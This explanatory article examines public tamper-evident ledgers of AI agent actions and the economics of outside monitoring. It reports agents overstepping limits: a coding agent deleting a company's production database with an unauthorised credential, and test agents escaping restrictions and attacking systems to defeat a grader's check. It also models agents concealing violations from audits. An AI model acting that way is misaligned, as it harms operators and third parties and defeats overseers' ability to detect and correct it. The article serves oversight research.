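# Public Ledgers of AI Agent Actions and Oversight by Outside Volunteers

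## What a public action ledger is and what it is supposed to do

A public action ledger is a record of what autonomous AI agents do that anyone can read and nobody can alter unnoticed. An autonomous agent is an AI system that takes actions such as running commands, editing pages or making payments with little step-by-step human direction. Similar public records have existed for years in other fields, such as blockchains, wiki edit histories and logs of web certificates. Supporters of a ledger for agents hope that outsiders, many of them unpaid, would read it, notice misuse and work out who was responsible, and that this would discourage further misuse.

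Agents mostly work without a public action ledger. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their bookings. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had met an obstacle during a routine task in a test environment, used a credential that nobody had given it for that task, and deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, and it also removed the backups that PocketOS could see.

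Crane detected the deletion quickly and alerted Railway's chief executive on the social network X within ten minutes, but the recovery was slow. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether the data was recoverable, and he was running the business from a three-month-old backup while customers rebuilt their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the recovery at two days, and *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed the recovery on the Monday. On 1 May, a week after the deletion, Railway (2026) announced that volumes deleted this way would now stay recoverable for 48 hours.

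Outsiders know about the deletion only from the parties involved, who disagree. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a credential could do. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, answered that narrower credentials existed but that the set-up process had not made the choice obvious. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, whereas Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also keeps copies off site and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Any logs that could settle these points belong to companies with a stake in the answer, and each company could edit its own log before showing it. Neither man accuses the other side of doing so, but readers have no way to check. Crane also relied on the agent's written "confession", which is weaker evidence than he made it out to be, because the model generated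 it afterwards, when he asked for it, and a language model can produce a fluent explanation of its conduct whether or not the explanation is true.

Larger incidents leave the public in the same position. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organisations, a week after OpenAI disclosed similar incidents, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September the two companies and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but there is no common record anyone could use to check that number.

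### The parties and the tools

Accounts of the PocketOS deletion name four companies with different roles. The *operator*, here PocketOS, is the person or organisation that runs an agent. The *developer*, here Anthropic, built the underlying model. Cursor's maker built the agent around that model, and Railway hosted the data. Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, while Computing found that many users on X blamed PocketOS. The accounts include no *monitor*, meaning anyone who reads a public log in search of suspicious entries. A monitor can be a paid analyst, a volunteer, or a program written by either.

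The technology for a trustworthy log is older than the agents. A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file yields a completely different 64. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, then altering an old entry breaks every link that follows. An operator who holds the whole chain can still recalculate it from the altered entry onward, so the protection is only as good as the copy of a recent hash that somebody else holds. (Merkle trees, which cover many entries with a single hash, make such copies cheap to keep.)

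A signer uses a secret key to produce a digital signature for a piece of data. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that secret key for exactly this data. The signature identifies the key but not who used it, so an agent or a thief who gets hold of the key can produce valid signatures.

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers. They add entries in blocks, each containing the hash of the previous block, and a set of rules determines which block comes next, so no participant can change past entries alone. This makes a blockchain convenient for an operator that wants to record a hash it cannot later change. The chain can show that a record existed by a certain time, but not that the record was true when it was written.

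Few agent builders have adopted any of this. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks records on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. Only two of the existing approaches it surveys offer any tamper-evident record, in which readers can detect changes but not prevent them.

### Who can read what

A forgery-proof log is of little use to volunteers if nobody outside the company may read it, so access matters as much as cryptography. Logs are ordinarily private, and the operator, toolmaker or host that keeps them shows them only when it chooses to or when a court orders it to. Private logs are cheap and protect customers, but outsiders have to trust the keeper's account.

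An operator can instead keep the entries private and publish their hashes. Such a hash is a *commitment*, which fixes the content of a record without revealing it. If Railway had published an hourly hash of its request log through April, it could have released the relevant entries in May with proof that it had not changed them since. This helps in a dispute over a known event, but it gives volunteers nothing to search, because a hash does not show whether an entry records a theft or a weather query.

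Fully public logs are rarer. The non-profit Sage runs one in AI Village, a project in which several AI agents pursue goals on their own computers and anyone can replay what they did. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents, instructed to perform random acts of kindness, sent the programmer Rob Pike an unrequested thank-you email, which made him furious. Simon Willison, a software developer outside the project, used the replays to trace how the email came about. His newsletter *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* dates his findings to 26 December, a day after the email. The email already carried the project's name, so the log's contribution was the sequence of steps behind it.

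Some public records include agents' actions even though nobody designed them with agents in mind. Wikis keep edit histories so that editors can undo one another's changes, and an agent that edits a page leaves an entry like anyone else's. Wiki volunteers came across stray AI agents this way in 2026. Public blockchains likewise record payments that agents make. In both cases, the entry may not show that an agent made it.

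### Detection, attribution, deterrence

The case for a public ledger is that outsiders reading it will detect misuse and be able to attribute it to someone, and that the prospect of both will deter it. Outsiders can detect misuse only if the ledger has an entry for the action and someone reads that entry. To attribute the misuse, they also need a link from the entry to a responsible party. Deterrence requires all of this plus a consequence, and the person deciding whether to misbehave has to expect that consequence.

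A ledger entry can show that an action happened without recording enough to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits what the agent asked for and what came back. They also prove that if a rule depends on a certain field, such as whether a human approved the action, and the log never records that field, no number of other entries can show whether the agent kept the rule. Compliance is then undecidable, which is in one respect worse than a violation because nobody can act on it.

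A token transfer in February 2026 shows that a public entry can record an action without explaining it. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a developer who writes as pashpashpash describes giving an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave it five per cent of the supply. After a crash, the agent restarted with no memory of that gift. It then tried to send about $300 worth of the token to a stranger who had asked for money, but sent its entire holding of 52 million tokens. The developer valued them at roughly $450,000, and ForkLog at about $250,000. People online messaged him about the transfer before he noticed it, though he does not say how long that took, and he reports no recovery of the tokens. The entry was public, many people had seen it and the developer was known, but none of this explained why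 the transfer had happened. He first suspected an attack, then found the cause in his private session records.

Linking an action to a responsible party is also difficult. In the PocketOS case, the request carried a valid credential, and Abdelwahab wrote that Railway's system treated it exactly as it would have treated a command from a person or a routine script. A ledger built on such requests would have correctly pointed to PocketOS's account, but it would not have identified the agent, the toolmaker or the model. Responsibility in such systems often runs through a chain, from user to agent to add-on to outside service, and Nian and colleagues note that records tend to include the last actor in the chain but not the first.

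Deterrence is the most demanding claim, and it is easy to leave unclear who would be deterred. Crane's agent already had written instructions not to take destructive steps without permission. An agent that blunders is not weighing the risk of exposure, and no reader could have intervened in nine seconds. Exposure might still deter the operator who decides what an agent may access, or the customer who uses one to commit fraud. But a fraudster can switch to a tool that keeps no log, which criminologists call displacement. The consequence that mattered in April came from publicity, when Railway added its 48-hour delay after a customer's complaint had spread across the internet. That delay protects data regardless of who or what sends the request, so it requires no attribution.

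### Where the idea came from

For AI agents, the usual starting point is *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a twelve-author paper presented in June 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The paper acknowledges that agents at the time sometimes struggled with simple tasks, but considers what would follow if they improved. One risk it describes is that an agent might take several consequential actions in quick succession before any human noticed. It defines "visibility" as information about where, why and how agents are used, and by whom. It also splits the operator's role between a *deployer*, who runs the system and serves it to customers, and a *user*, who gives it instructions.

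The paper examined three measures. An *agent identifier* would show that an agent took an action, and perhaps which agent. It could come with an "agent card" listing the underlying model, the permissions and goals of that copy of the agent, and the people and companies behind it. If a regulator received reports of an agent running financial scams, it could match the identifier on the transactions to a card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. *Real-time monitoring* would flag or stop bad behaviour as it happened. It does not require anyone to store the data, but it works better for enforcing clear rules, such as spending caps, than for catching harms that emerge slowly. *Activity logs* would record inputs and outputs for later investigation, and might have to be kept after the agent stops running, since some harms surface only then.

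None of this was a public ledger. Deployers and the companies whose tools agents use would keep the logs. To protect privacy, Chan and colleagues wanted each outside party to see only the minimum it needed: statistics for some purposes, records without names for others, and identifiable records only if the party showed a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approved. If agents run people's errands, a record of what the agents did is close to a record of what those people did. Business customers were already buying services that promised to keep no logs.

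The paper's other concern was power. A few companies supply most of the computing on which agents run, so monitoring those companies' customers would come close to monitoring society at large. If banks and websites admitted only agents from certified deployers, users might be stuck with deployers who logged everything or served them badly. The paper suggested voluntary standards, limits on which services could demand identifiers, and a free certifier modelled on Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that issues certificates to websites. It recommended more research before anyone put the measures into force. Full publication would ease the concern about power but aggravate the other one, because everyone, including stalkers and competitors, could see the record instead of just a few companies.

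*Visibility into AI Agents* describes two further gaps. People can run agents on their own machines, where no deployer is watching, and those with bad intentions have a strong reason to do so. Knowing what agents do also does not give the people they harm any power to stop them. Chan's summary of the paper adds that there would be a lot of data and that delays in acting on it could be harmful.

Later writers moved the idea a little closer to outside oversight. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged governments to support identifiers that name the accountable developer and give third-party researchers something to analyse. A few months later, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) still found that visibility into agents was limited. Nian and colleagues observe that the 2024 paper classified possible measures but did not build a working audit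 system.

The evidence on public ledgers comes from several kinds of sources, each covering part of the subject. Mathematical proofs establish which alterations a log can expose, and economic models predict when watching should be worthwhile, given their assumptions. Tests of prototypes measure cost and accuracy on a small scale. Web certificates, blockchains and wikis provide years of data on real detection and response times, though mostly for the conduct of people and simple programs. Experiments can isolate the effect of being watched on people and on AI models, but in settings much more controlled than a live database.

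## What cryptography can and cannot prove about a log

Nobody can stop an operator from deleting files on its own computers, but cryptography can let someone else detect the deletion if they hold a small piece of data from before it happened. Cryptographic constructions differ in how much data the checker needs and which kinds of cheating they expose, and there are some kinds that none of them can detect.

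### Hash chains

Suppose an operator's agent has performed eight actions, recorded as entries 1 to 8 of a hash chain, and entry 3 is a $500 payment. If the operator later changes the $500 to $50, entry 3 no longer matches the hash stored in entry 4, and the operator has to rewrite entries 4 to 8 to hide the change.

No later entry contains the hash of entry 8, so the operator can alter or remove that entry without breaking a link. The operator can also cut off entries 6 to 8 and leave a valid chain of five. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a log for AI agents and found that a bare chain missed edits and deletions only at the final entry. This gap matters because an operator would most want to change the newest entries just after something has gone wrong. An outsider who holds the hash of entry 8 can detect such changes.

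*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) deals with machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets, and that an attacker may one day capture. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere, such as a bank's, start with the same secret key. For each entry, the machine uses the current key to calculate a tag over the hash chain. Nobody can produce this tag without the key. The machine then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. Nobody can reverse a hash, so an attacker who captures the machine after entry 8 finds the key for entry 9 but cannot recover the earlier keys. The attacker can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements. The trusted computer can calculate every key from the first one, so it will notice the deletion at the next contact. However, an attacker who arrives before the machine has replaced the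 key can rewrite the newest entry.

This suits a bank that checks its own wallets better than it suits a public ledger. Anyone who can check the tags holds the secret key and could forge them, so the operator cannot give the key to volunteers. A plain hash chain whose latest hash is signed and public needs no shared secret, but to show that an entry belongs to the chain, the operator has to supply everything after it. For a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, this means sending 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes, as Crosby and Wallach calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009).

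### Merkle trees and their proofs

Crosby and Wallach replaced the chain with a version of the Merkle tree, an older structure that joins hashes in pairs. For the log of eight entries, the operator hashes each entry to get h1 through h8. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, does the same with the other pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains.

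```
                root
            /           \
      h1234               h5678
      /   \               /   \
  h12       h34       h56       h78
  / \       / \       / \       / \
h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Suppose that the operator has published the root and that the customer who received the $500 wants proof that the payment is in the log. The customer has a copy of entry 3. The operator supplies three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, and the customer does the following:

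1. Hash entry 3 to get h3, then hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
2. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
3. Hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the published root.

If the two match, entry 3 is in the log, word for word and in third place. This is an *inclusion proof*, and it works without showing the customer any of the other seven entries. If the operator had changed the amount to $50, h3 would be different, and so would h34, h1234 and the root. The operator would then have to find substitute hashes that lead to the same root, which is not feasible with a sound hash function. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the technical specification for logs of web certificates by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, also puts one fixed byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

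Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries needs three hashes, one of sixteen needs four, and one of 1,048,576 needs 20. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for that last log is 640 bytes long. Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced proofs of about 3,100 bytes for the log of 80 million entries. These are longer than the minimum, partly because each also traces a path to the newest entry, but they are still far smaller than 800 megabytes.

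An inclusion proof ties an entry to one root, but the operator publishes a new root whenever the log grows. A *consistency proof* ties an old root to a new one. Suppose a volunteer saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of h1234 with h56. Now the log has eight entries, and the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The volunteer hashes h1234 with h56 and checks that the result matches the saved root, then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, and checks that the hash of h1234 with h5678 matches the new root. Both calculations use h1234 and h56, so the first six entries have not changed. Laurie and colleagues put the upper limit for a consistency proof at one hash more than an inclusion proof needs, or 21 hashes for a log of about a million entries.

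Crosby and Wallach define tamper evidence by combining consistency proofs and inclusion proofs. If the operator can give a valid consistency proof between an older and a newer root, and valid inclusion proofs for the entries at a given position under both roots, the two entries must be identical. An operator that has changed the entry will fail at least one of these three checks.

Cryptographic checks expose tampering only if somebody carries them out. An operator that knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with entries covered only by that root, so Crosby and Wallach want every root to have some chance of an audit. Random sampling works well against repeated cheating. If auditors check a random tenth of the roots, an operator that later contradicts fifty of them has about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection. An operator that contradicts only one has a 90% chance, and an operator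 of AI agents may well want to alter just a single entry, such as the record of a deleted database.

### Split views and witnesses

All of these checks apply to a single copy of the log, but a dishonest operator can keep two. Suppose version A contains the $500 payment as entry 3, and version B contains a harmless file search in its place. The operator shows A to the customer, who expects to see the payment, and B to the volunteers. Each version has its own correctly calculated root, so every proof the customer or the volunteers request succeeds against the root of the version they were shown. This is called a *split view*, or equivocation. Laurie and colleagues concede that it defeats the auditing in their specification, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

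The deception fails once one person sees both roots. Two logs of eight entries with different roots cannot have the same contents, and if the operator signed both roots, the pair is evidence of misconduct that anyone can check. If one version is longer, the person can ask for a consistency proof showing that it extends the shorter one, and the operator cannot produce one. The operator also cannot merge the versions later. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft design for directories of encryption keys, describes such a fork as permanent. To avoid detection, the operator therefore has to keep the two audiences from comparing roots for as long as the log exists.

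A root is only 32 bytes long, so comparing roots takes little work. In Crosby and Wallach's design, people who submit entries pass every root they receive to auditors, who exchange roots among themselves. The operator can also publish the root where everyone will see the same one, such as in a newspaper or on a blockchain.

A *witness* is an independent party that compares roots automatically. The operator sends it each new root with a consistency proof. The witness checks that the new root extends the last one it signed, then countersigns it, and readers reject any root without enough countersignatures. The witness has to remember the last root because a witness that only timestamped roots would sign both branches of a split log. Each branch passes its own checks, as Mih (2026) points out in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a proposed standard for logs that stay on the operator's own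 machines.

Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a working public directory of encryption keys. Its users accept a root only if two of three named witnesses have countersigned it. Each witness stores only the latest root it has seen, and countersigning takes less than a second.

Countersignatures from two of three witnesses are enough because any two pairs share a witness, and an honest witness will not sign conflicting roots. If readers accepted any three of ten witnesses, two separate groups of three could countersign different versions of the log. Monitors would then have to see countersignatures from at least eight of the ten, Valsorda writes, because any group of eight must share a witness with any group of three.

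The witness shared by two overlapping quorums must also be honest. Valsorda says the remaining danger is a quorum of witnesses colluding with the log, but under a two-of-three rule one dishonest witness is enough. It signs both versions of the log, and the operator shows a different version to each of the other two witnesses. In the directory's own list, Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the three witnesses, so in principle it could carry out this attack alone, unless a monitor insisted on all three countersignatures. Mih would not count a witness that the operator runs.

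The number of independent organisations matters more than the number of machines. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians hold 15 purpose-built witness devices, but one organisation, Google's TrustFabric team, is responsible for all of them.

Witnessing also limits how long an operator can change entries undetected. Until a witness has countersigned a root that covers an entry, outsiders have no more reason to trust that entry than if the log had no witnesses. An operator that publishes a root every hour therefore has about an hour to rewrite or backdate its latest entries. Mih's proposal requires operators that publish roots to declare a maximum interval between them, so that a missing root serves as a warning.

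### Entries written after a compromise

Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect the entries a machine writes after an attacker has taken control of it, and later designs share this limit. By then the attacker has the current key and can make the machine write anything. A misbehaving AI agent that can run commands on the machine that keeps its log is in much the same position as the attacker, even though nobody has broken in.

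Entries made before an attacker takes control remain protected, but readers may not know which entries those are. The attacker can leave the old entries alone and keep adding plausible new ones, which Schneier and Kelsey call the primary limitation of their scheme. They also note that a sufficiently sneaky attacker might log a phony attack hours after the real one. Anyone who then calculated the detection delay from the log would get a figure that was hours too short.

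A machine with a reliable connection can protect its log by sending each entry to a trusted computer as it writes it. A machine that is often offline should connect more often if it is more likely to be compromised. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record one another's latest hashes in their own logs, so that an attacker who captures one machine cannot rewrite its past entries without contradicting the other logs. These measures protect more of the entries written before a compromise, but they do not make the entries written after it any more trustworthy.

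The 1998 scheme assumes that the logging machine can be trusted until someone takes it over. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log keeper may be dishonest from the start, which fits a public ledger of agents' actions better, since the operator may have the most to hide. Their protection depends on the clients being separate from the log keeper. Clients submit entries, the log keeper returns a signed root, and each client can check that its entry was included. If the operator's agent submits the entries and the same operator keeps the log, no independent party can make that check.

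### Actions that never reach the log

Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks a link, which makes the deletion detectable. But if the agent acts between entries 3 and 4 and nobody records the action, every hash in the log is the same as if the action had not taken place. No proof based on those hashes can reveal the omission, so cryptography cannot establish *completeness*, the property that every action appears in the log.

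Crosby and Wallach extend their hash tree so that an operator can prove that a search returned every matching entry in the log. Each hash carries a label that summarises the entries beneath it, such as the largest payment among them. A volunteer who asks for all payments above $10,000 receives the matching entries, plus one hash for each branch that the operator left out, with a label showing that nothing in that branch exceeds $10,000. The root hash depends on the labels, so the operator cannot leave out a large payment without detection. This would spare volunteers from downloading millions of entries, although the log's designer has to choose the labels in advance and whoever submits an entry has to label it correctly. The proof covers only what is in the log, so it cannot reveal a payment that the agent never logged.

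Witnesses cannot tell whether an operator has left actions out of a log, because they see only the log's root hashes. Mih notes that a witnessed log also does not show that it is the operator's only log. Outsiders can find an omission by comparing the log with a record from another source, such as the recipient's bank statement or the cloud host's list of requests. For web certificates, browsers can enforce logging by refusing any certificate that is not in a log. Most agent actions, such as deleting a database, have no such checkpoint and take effect whether or not anyone logs them.

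Trusted hardware is a partial remedy. Suppose every command from the agent has to pass through a gateway, a program that logs each command before forwarding it. The operator could secretly run an altered gateway that skips some entries. To rule this out, a special chip hashes the gateway's code when it loads and signs the hash with a key the operator cannot extract. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a published version of the code, which anyone can inspect. This is called hardware attestation. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) follows the US standards agency NIST in defining it as a signature over measurements held securely in hardware, which the requester then validates.

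Bindschaedler and colleagues propose attested gateways for AI agents as future work. Readers would no longer have to trust the operator to leave logging switched on. Instead, they would have to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip soundly and kept its keys safe, that the published code logs every command, and that the agent had no other way to act. The chip cannot confirm the last of these. If the agent also acted through a second computer or an unmonitored connection, the attested log would be genuine but incomplete.

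Physical access is another problem for trusted hardware. Crosby and Wallach prefer auditing because trusted hardware has to withstand an attacker who can handle it freely. An operator that keeps the chip in its own building has that access. If the operator rents the machine from a cloud company, the company has the access instead, and readers have to trust the company.

### False entries

A log preserves statements whether or not they are true. If an agent writes "backup completed" when no backup exists, the entry still gets a valid hash, a place in the tree and every witness's countersignature. Witnesses do not read the entries and could not judge whether they are accurate. A signature shows only whose key signed the statement. Attested hardware can show that a gateway forwarded a command and received a particular reply, but the reply may be wrong.

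The log does keep the false statement as evidence. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency does not prevent dishonest issuers but holds them accountable. Once outsiders hold the root, the operator can no longer withdraw the entry or claim to have written something else, and anyone who later finds that the backup never existed can compare the entry with what they found.

That requires a reader who knows independently whether an entry is true. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares an unread log to shop security cameras that nobody is watching, which record a theft but don't stop the thief from leaving. Reading the log may not be enough, however. Users of Valsorda's directory can look up their own address and see whether the key listed there is theirs. A volunteer who reads "backup completed" in a stranger's log would need the operator, the host or a customer to confirm it.

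## What economic theory predicts about deterrence and volunteer watchers

A faithful log deters misuse only if would-be offenders expect to lose more from exposure than they gain from the offence. Economists usually start from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, which treats crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort elsewhere. Punishment therefore deters when the expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the probability of receiving it) exceeds the gain.

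On a public ledger, the probability of punishment is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of correct attribution. Suppose an operator can gain $10,000 by using an agent to defraud customers, and the penalty is $200,000. Monitors detect 20% of such frauds and correctly attribute 20% of those they detect. The probability of punishment is then 4% and the expected penalty is $8,000, so the fraud still pays. If either detection or attribution rose to 25%, the operator would break even. If operators were anonymous and attribution impossible, the expected penalty would be zero even with perfect detection.

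In theory, a larger penalty can make up for a low probability of being punished. Becker reports, however, that people with judicial experience commonly think offenders respond more to that probability than to the severity of the punishment, and that no prominent theory of the time explained why. A fine also deters only up to the amount the offender can pay. If the operator's only reachable asset is a wallet holding $5,000, a $200,000 fine deters no more than a $5,000 fine.

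Becker's essay also offers early, circumstantial evidence of displacement. The ratio of cash to consumer spending in the United States fell for sixty years before 1929, then rose from 0.05 to 0.08 by 1965. Becker thought growing illegal activity could explain the reversal, since cash leaves no record.

### Blaming the wrong party

Multiplying the two probabilities understates the difficulty when there are several suspects. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several potential attackers and one defender, who sees an unreliable signal of whether an attack happened and who was behind it. The defender benefits from retaliating against the right attacker and loses by retaliating against the wrong one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that attacker more and the others less. The others then have less to fear,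 so they attack more too.

Better detection can weaken deterrence in this model if the additional attacks are hard to attribute. For example, a certain pattern of ledger entries might point to operator A with 80% confidence, and monitors act on it. New software then detects misuse by operators B and C that leaves the same pattern. Confidence in A's guilt falls to 50%, so the monitors hold back and A is safer than before. Requiring near-certainty can also weaken deterrence, because it stops monitors from acting on evidence that used to be good enough.

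In the model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence. Missing an attack rather than blaming the wrong attacker also strengthens it, because wrong attributions make the defender less willing to act on the next signal. Baliga and colleagues recall a case from 1998, when American investigators first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Volunteers reading a ledger have fewer resources for avoiding such mistakes than the Pentagon had.

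### Random checks

Nobody can examine every entry on a busy ledger, but game theory suggests that deterrence doesn't require it. In an *inspection game*, an operator decides whether to break a rule while a monitor decides whether to pay for a check. If the monitor always checks, the operator complies and the checks waste money. If the monitor therefore stops checking, the operator breaks the rule. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably.

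If a check always reveals both the offence and the culprit, an operator facing the same $10,000 gain and $200,000 penalty breaks even when the chance of a check is 5%. Checking slightly more than 5% of cases is therefore enough to deter fraud, as long as the operator cannot predict which ones. If only one detected fraud in five leads to the right operator, as assumed earlier, the monitor would have to check more than 25%.

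The monitor's incentives are the weak point. Suppose a check costs $50 and catching an offence is worth $1,000 to the monitor. Checking then pays only if more than 5% of operators offend. If fewer do, the monitor stops checking and offending rises again. In equilibrium, 5% offend whatever the penalty is, and doubling the penalty only halves the amount of checking.

A monitor who can commit to a checking rate avoids this problem. In the example, announcing random checks of 6% of cases, and continuing them even when they find nothing, deters everyone. Volunteers are badly placed to make such a commitment. *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) finds that the monitor's wish to learn can partly substitute for it. Each check provides data about where to look next, so a monitor who plans ahead keeps checking even when the immediate benefit would not justify it, and the infraction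 rate falls. This favours regular monitors over one-time volunteers, who have no use for the data.

The checks must also stay unpredictable. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits in addition to those triggered by suspicious activity, because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* similarly argues that an AI system may have reason to behave well in both tests and real tasks if it cannot tell them apart.

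### Agents that can hide what they did

The models so far assume that the offender can't affect the monitor's evidence. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a provider (in most cases the agent's developer) writes the agent's training objective, sets the penalty for misconduct and commits to random audits. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it takes the unauthorised action, it also chooses how many resources to devote to concealment, which reduces the chance that an audit finds anything. Agents differ in how much they stand to gain, and all know the odds of an audit.

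In an invented example with payoffs in points of training score, an agent gains 10,000 points from an unauthorised action and loses 200,000 if the action is detected. With effort equivalent to 4,000 points, the agent can conceal the action well enough that an audit finds it only one time in five.

| Chance of an audit | Payoff without concealment | Payoff with concealment | Best choice | Chance of detection |
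|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 5,600 | violate openly | 1% |
| 4% | 2,000 | 4,400 | violate and conceal | 0.8% |
| 10% | −10,000 | 2,000 | violate and conceal | 2% |
| 16% | −22,000 | −400 | comply | none needed |

Going from 1% to 4% makes this agent harder to catch. The same increase deters an agent with only 3,000 points to gain, which would have violated openly at 1% but would lose points at 4% whether or not it hid the violation. Gans and Holden prove that, in general, more auditing deters some violations, while those that remain are better hidden. The chance of catching a persistent violator can fall, and the harm it does to third parties can rise. Nordqvist (2026) concludes in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that a falling detection rate does not necessarily mean the problem has gone away.

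Full deterrence in the example takes an audit rate of at least 15%. This threshold is the net gain after concealment (6,000) divided by both the chance that an audit still finds the evidence (0.2) and the penalty (200,000). The provider has to use the level of concealment that gives the highest threshold. The provider also sets the penalty, so it could make the penalty ten times larger and audit only 1.5% of the time. But if giving up 4,000 points made concealment perfect, the chance of finding the evidence would be zero, and no penalty or audit rate would be enough.

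Rare audits can therefore deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot find out in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. The second condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose an agent can give up 500 points to learn whether its current task will be audited. It then violates only when no audit is coming and never incurs the penalty. The provider would have to audit 95% of tasks to make this unprofitable, however severe the penalty.

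A public ledger keeps monitoring largely secret, because it is hard for an agent to know which strangers will read an entry, or when. Witnessed roots help preserve evidence once it is in the log. However, an action that never reaches the log is perfectly concealed, and extra readers will not deter it if the agent gains more from it than it loses. Volunteers also have no control over the penalty.

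Gans and Holden apply the model to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to find answers by exploiting designated weaknesses, but many had already got them by unauthorised means. The benchmark's published description led these agents to expect a check on how they had got the answers, so they attacked further systems to defeat that check, which OpenAI's grader did not perform.

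The worst penalty the agents anticipated was disqualification, which meant losing at most the credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and stopping earned nothing, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than giving up. Gans and Holden conclude that the penalty was too small and that the grader, fixed in advance, was worth investigating. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' observed attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping, which makes a violation less attractive without more auditing. Their explanation fits the incident, but they wrote it afterwards, so the incident does not test their model.

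Telling agents truthfully that nobody will check is an unattractive remedy. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), a separate model of the same incident, argues that this amounts to announcing that cheating will go undetected. It favours raising the perceived chance of detection in other ways, such as planting decoy data that alert defenders to an attack. It also cautions that agents have every reason to attack an audit they believe is real and can reach. This is a reason to keep a ledger beyond the control of the agents it covers.

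### Who feels the penalty

Any money in an AI agent's wallet belongs to someone else. In Gans and Holden's model, the penalty is a lower training score rather than a fine. A lower score deters the agent only if training makes it avoid penalised actions. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty need not change how an agent ranks its options, and that an agent using the provider's resources may give up nothing of its own to conceal its actions. If a volunteer finds a violation in a public ledger after the model has finished training, the penalty can't change the model unless the developer trains it again.

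Operators can pay fines and lose customers, and they decide what an agent may access. A penalty gives them a new reason to be careful mainly when other people bear the damage, as in fraud. PocketOS had already lost its own database, so a fine would have added little to its incentive to prevent another deletion.

Developers control training and often the test environment. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that describing the Hugging Face breach as agents "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible. Penalizing the developer can also improve every agent built on the same model. But the developer has a financial reason to add a safeguard only if it costs less than the penalties it would prevent. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent 100 incidents, each with an expected penalty of $8,000,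 the developer saves $200,000 by leaving it out. If a ledger identifies only the operator's account, the developer's expected penalty remains zero.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In a simple game called the *volunteer's dilemma*, adding watchers lowers the chance that anyone reports a harmful entry. Every watcher has seen the entry and gains a benefit *b* if anyone reports it, but whoever reports it loses a smaller amount *c* in time and effort. A lone watcher reports the entry, but when there are several, each would prefer that someone else did.

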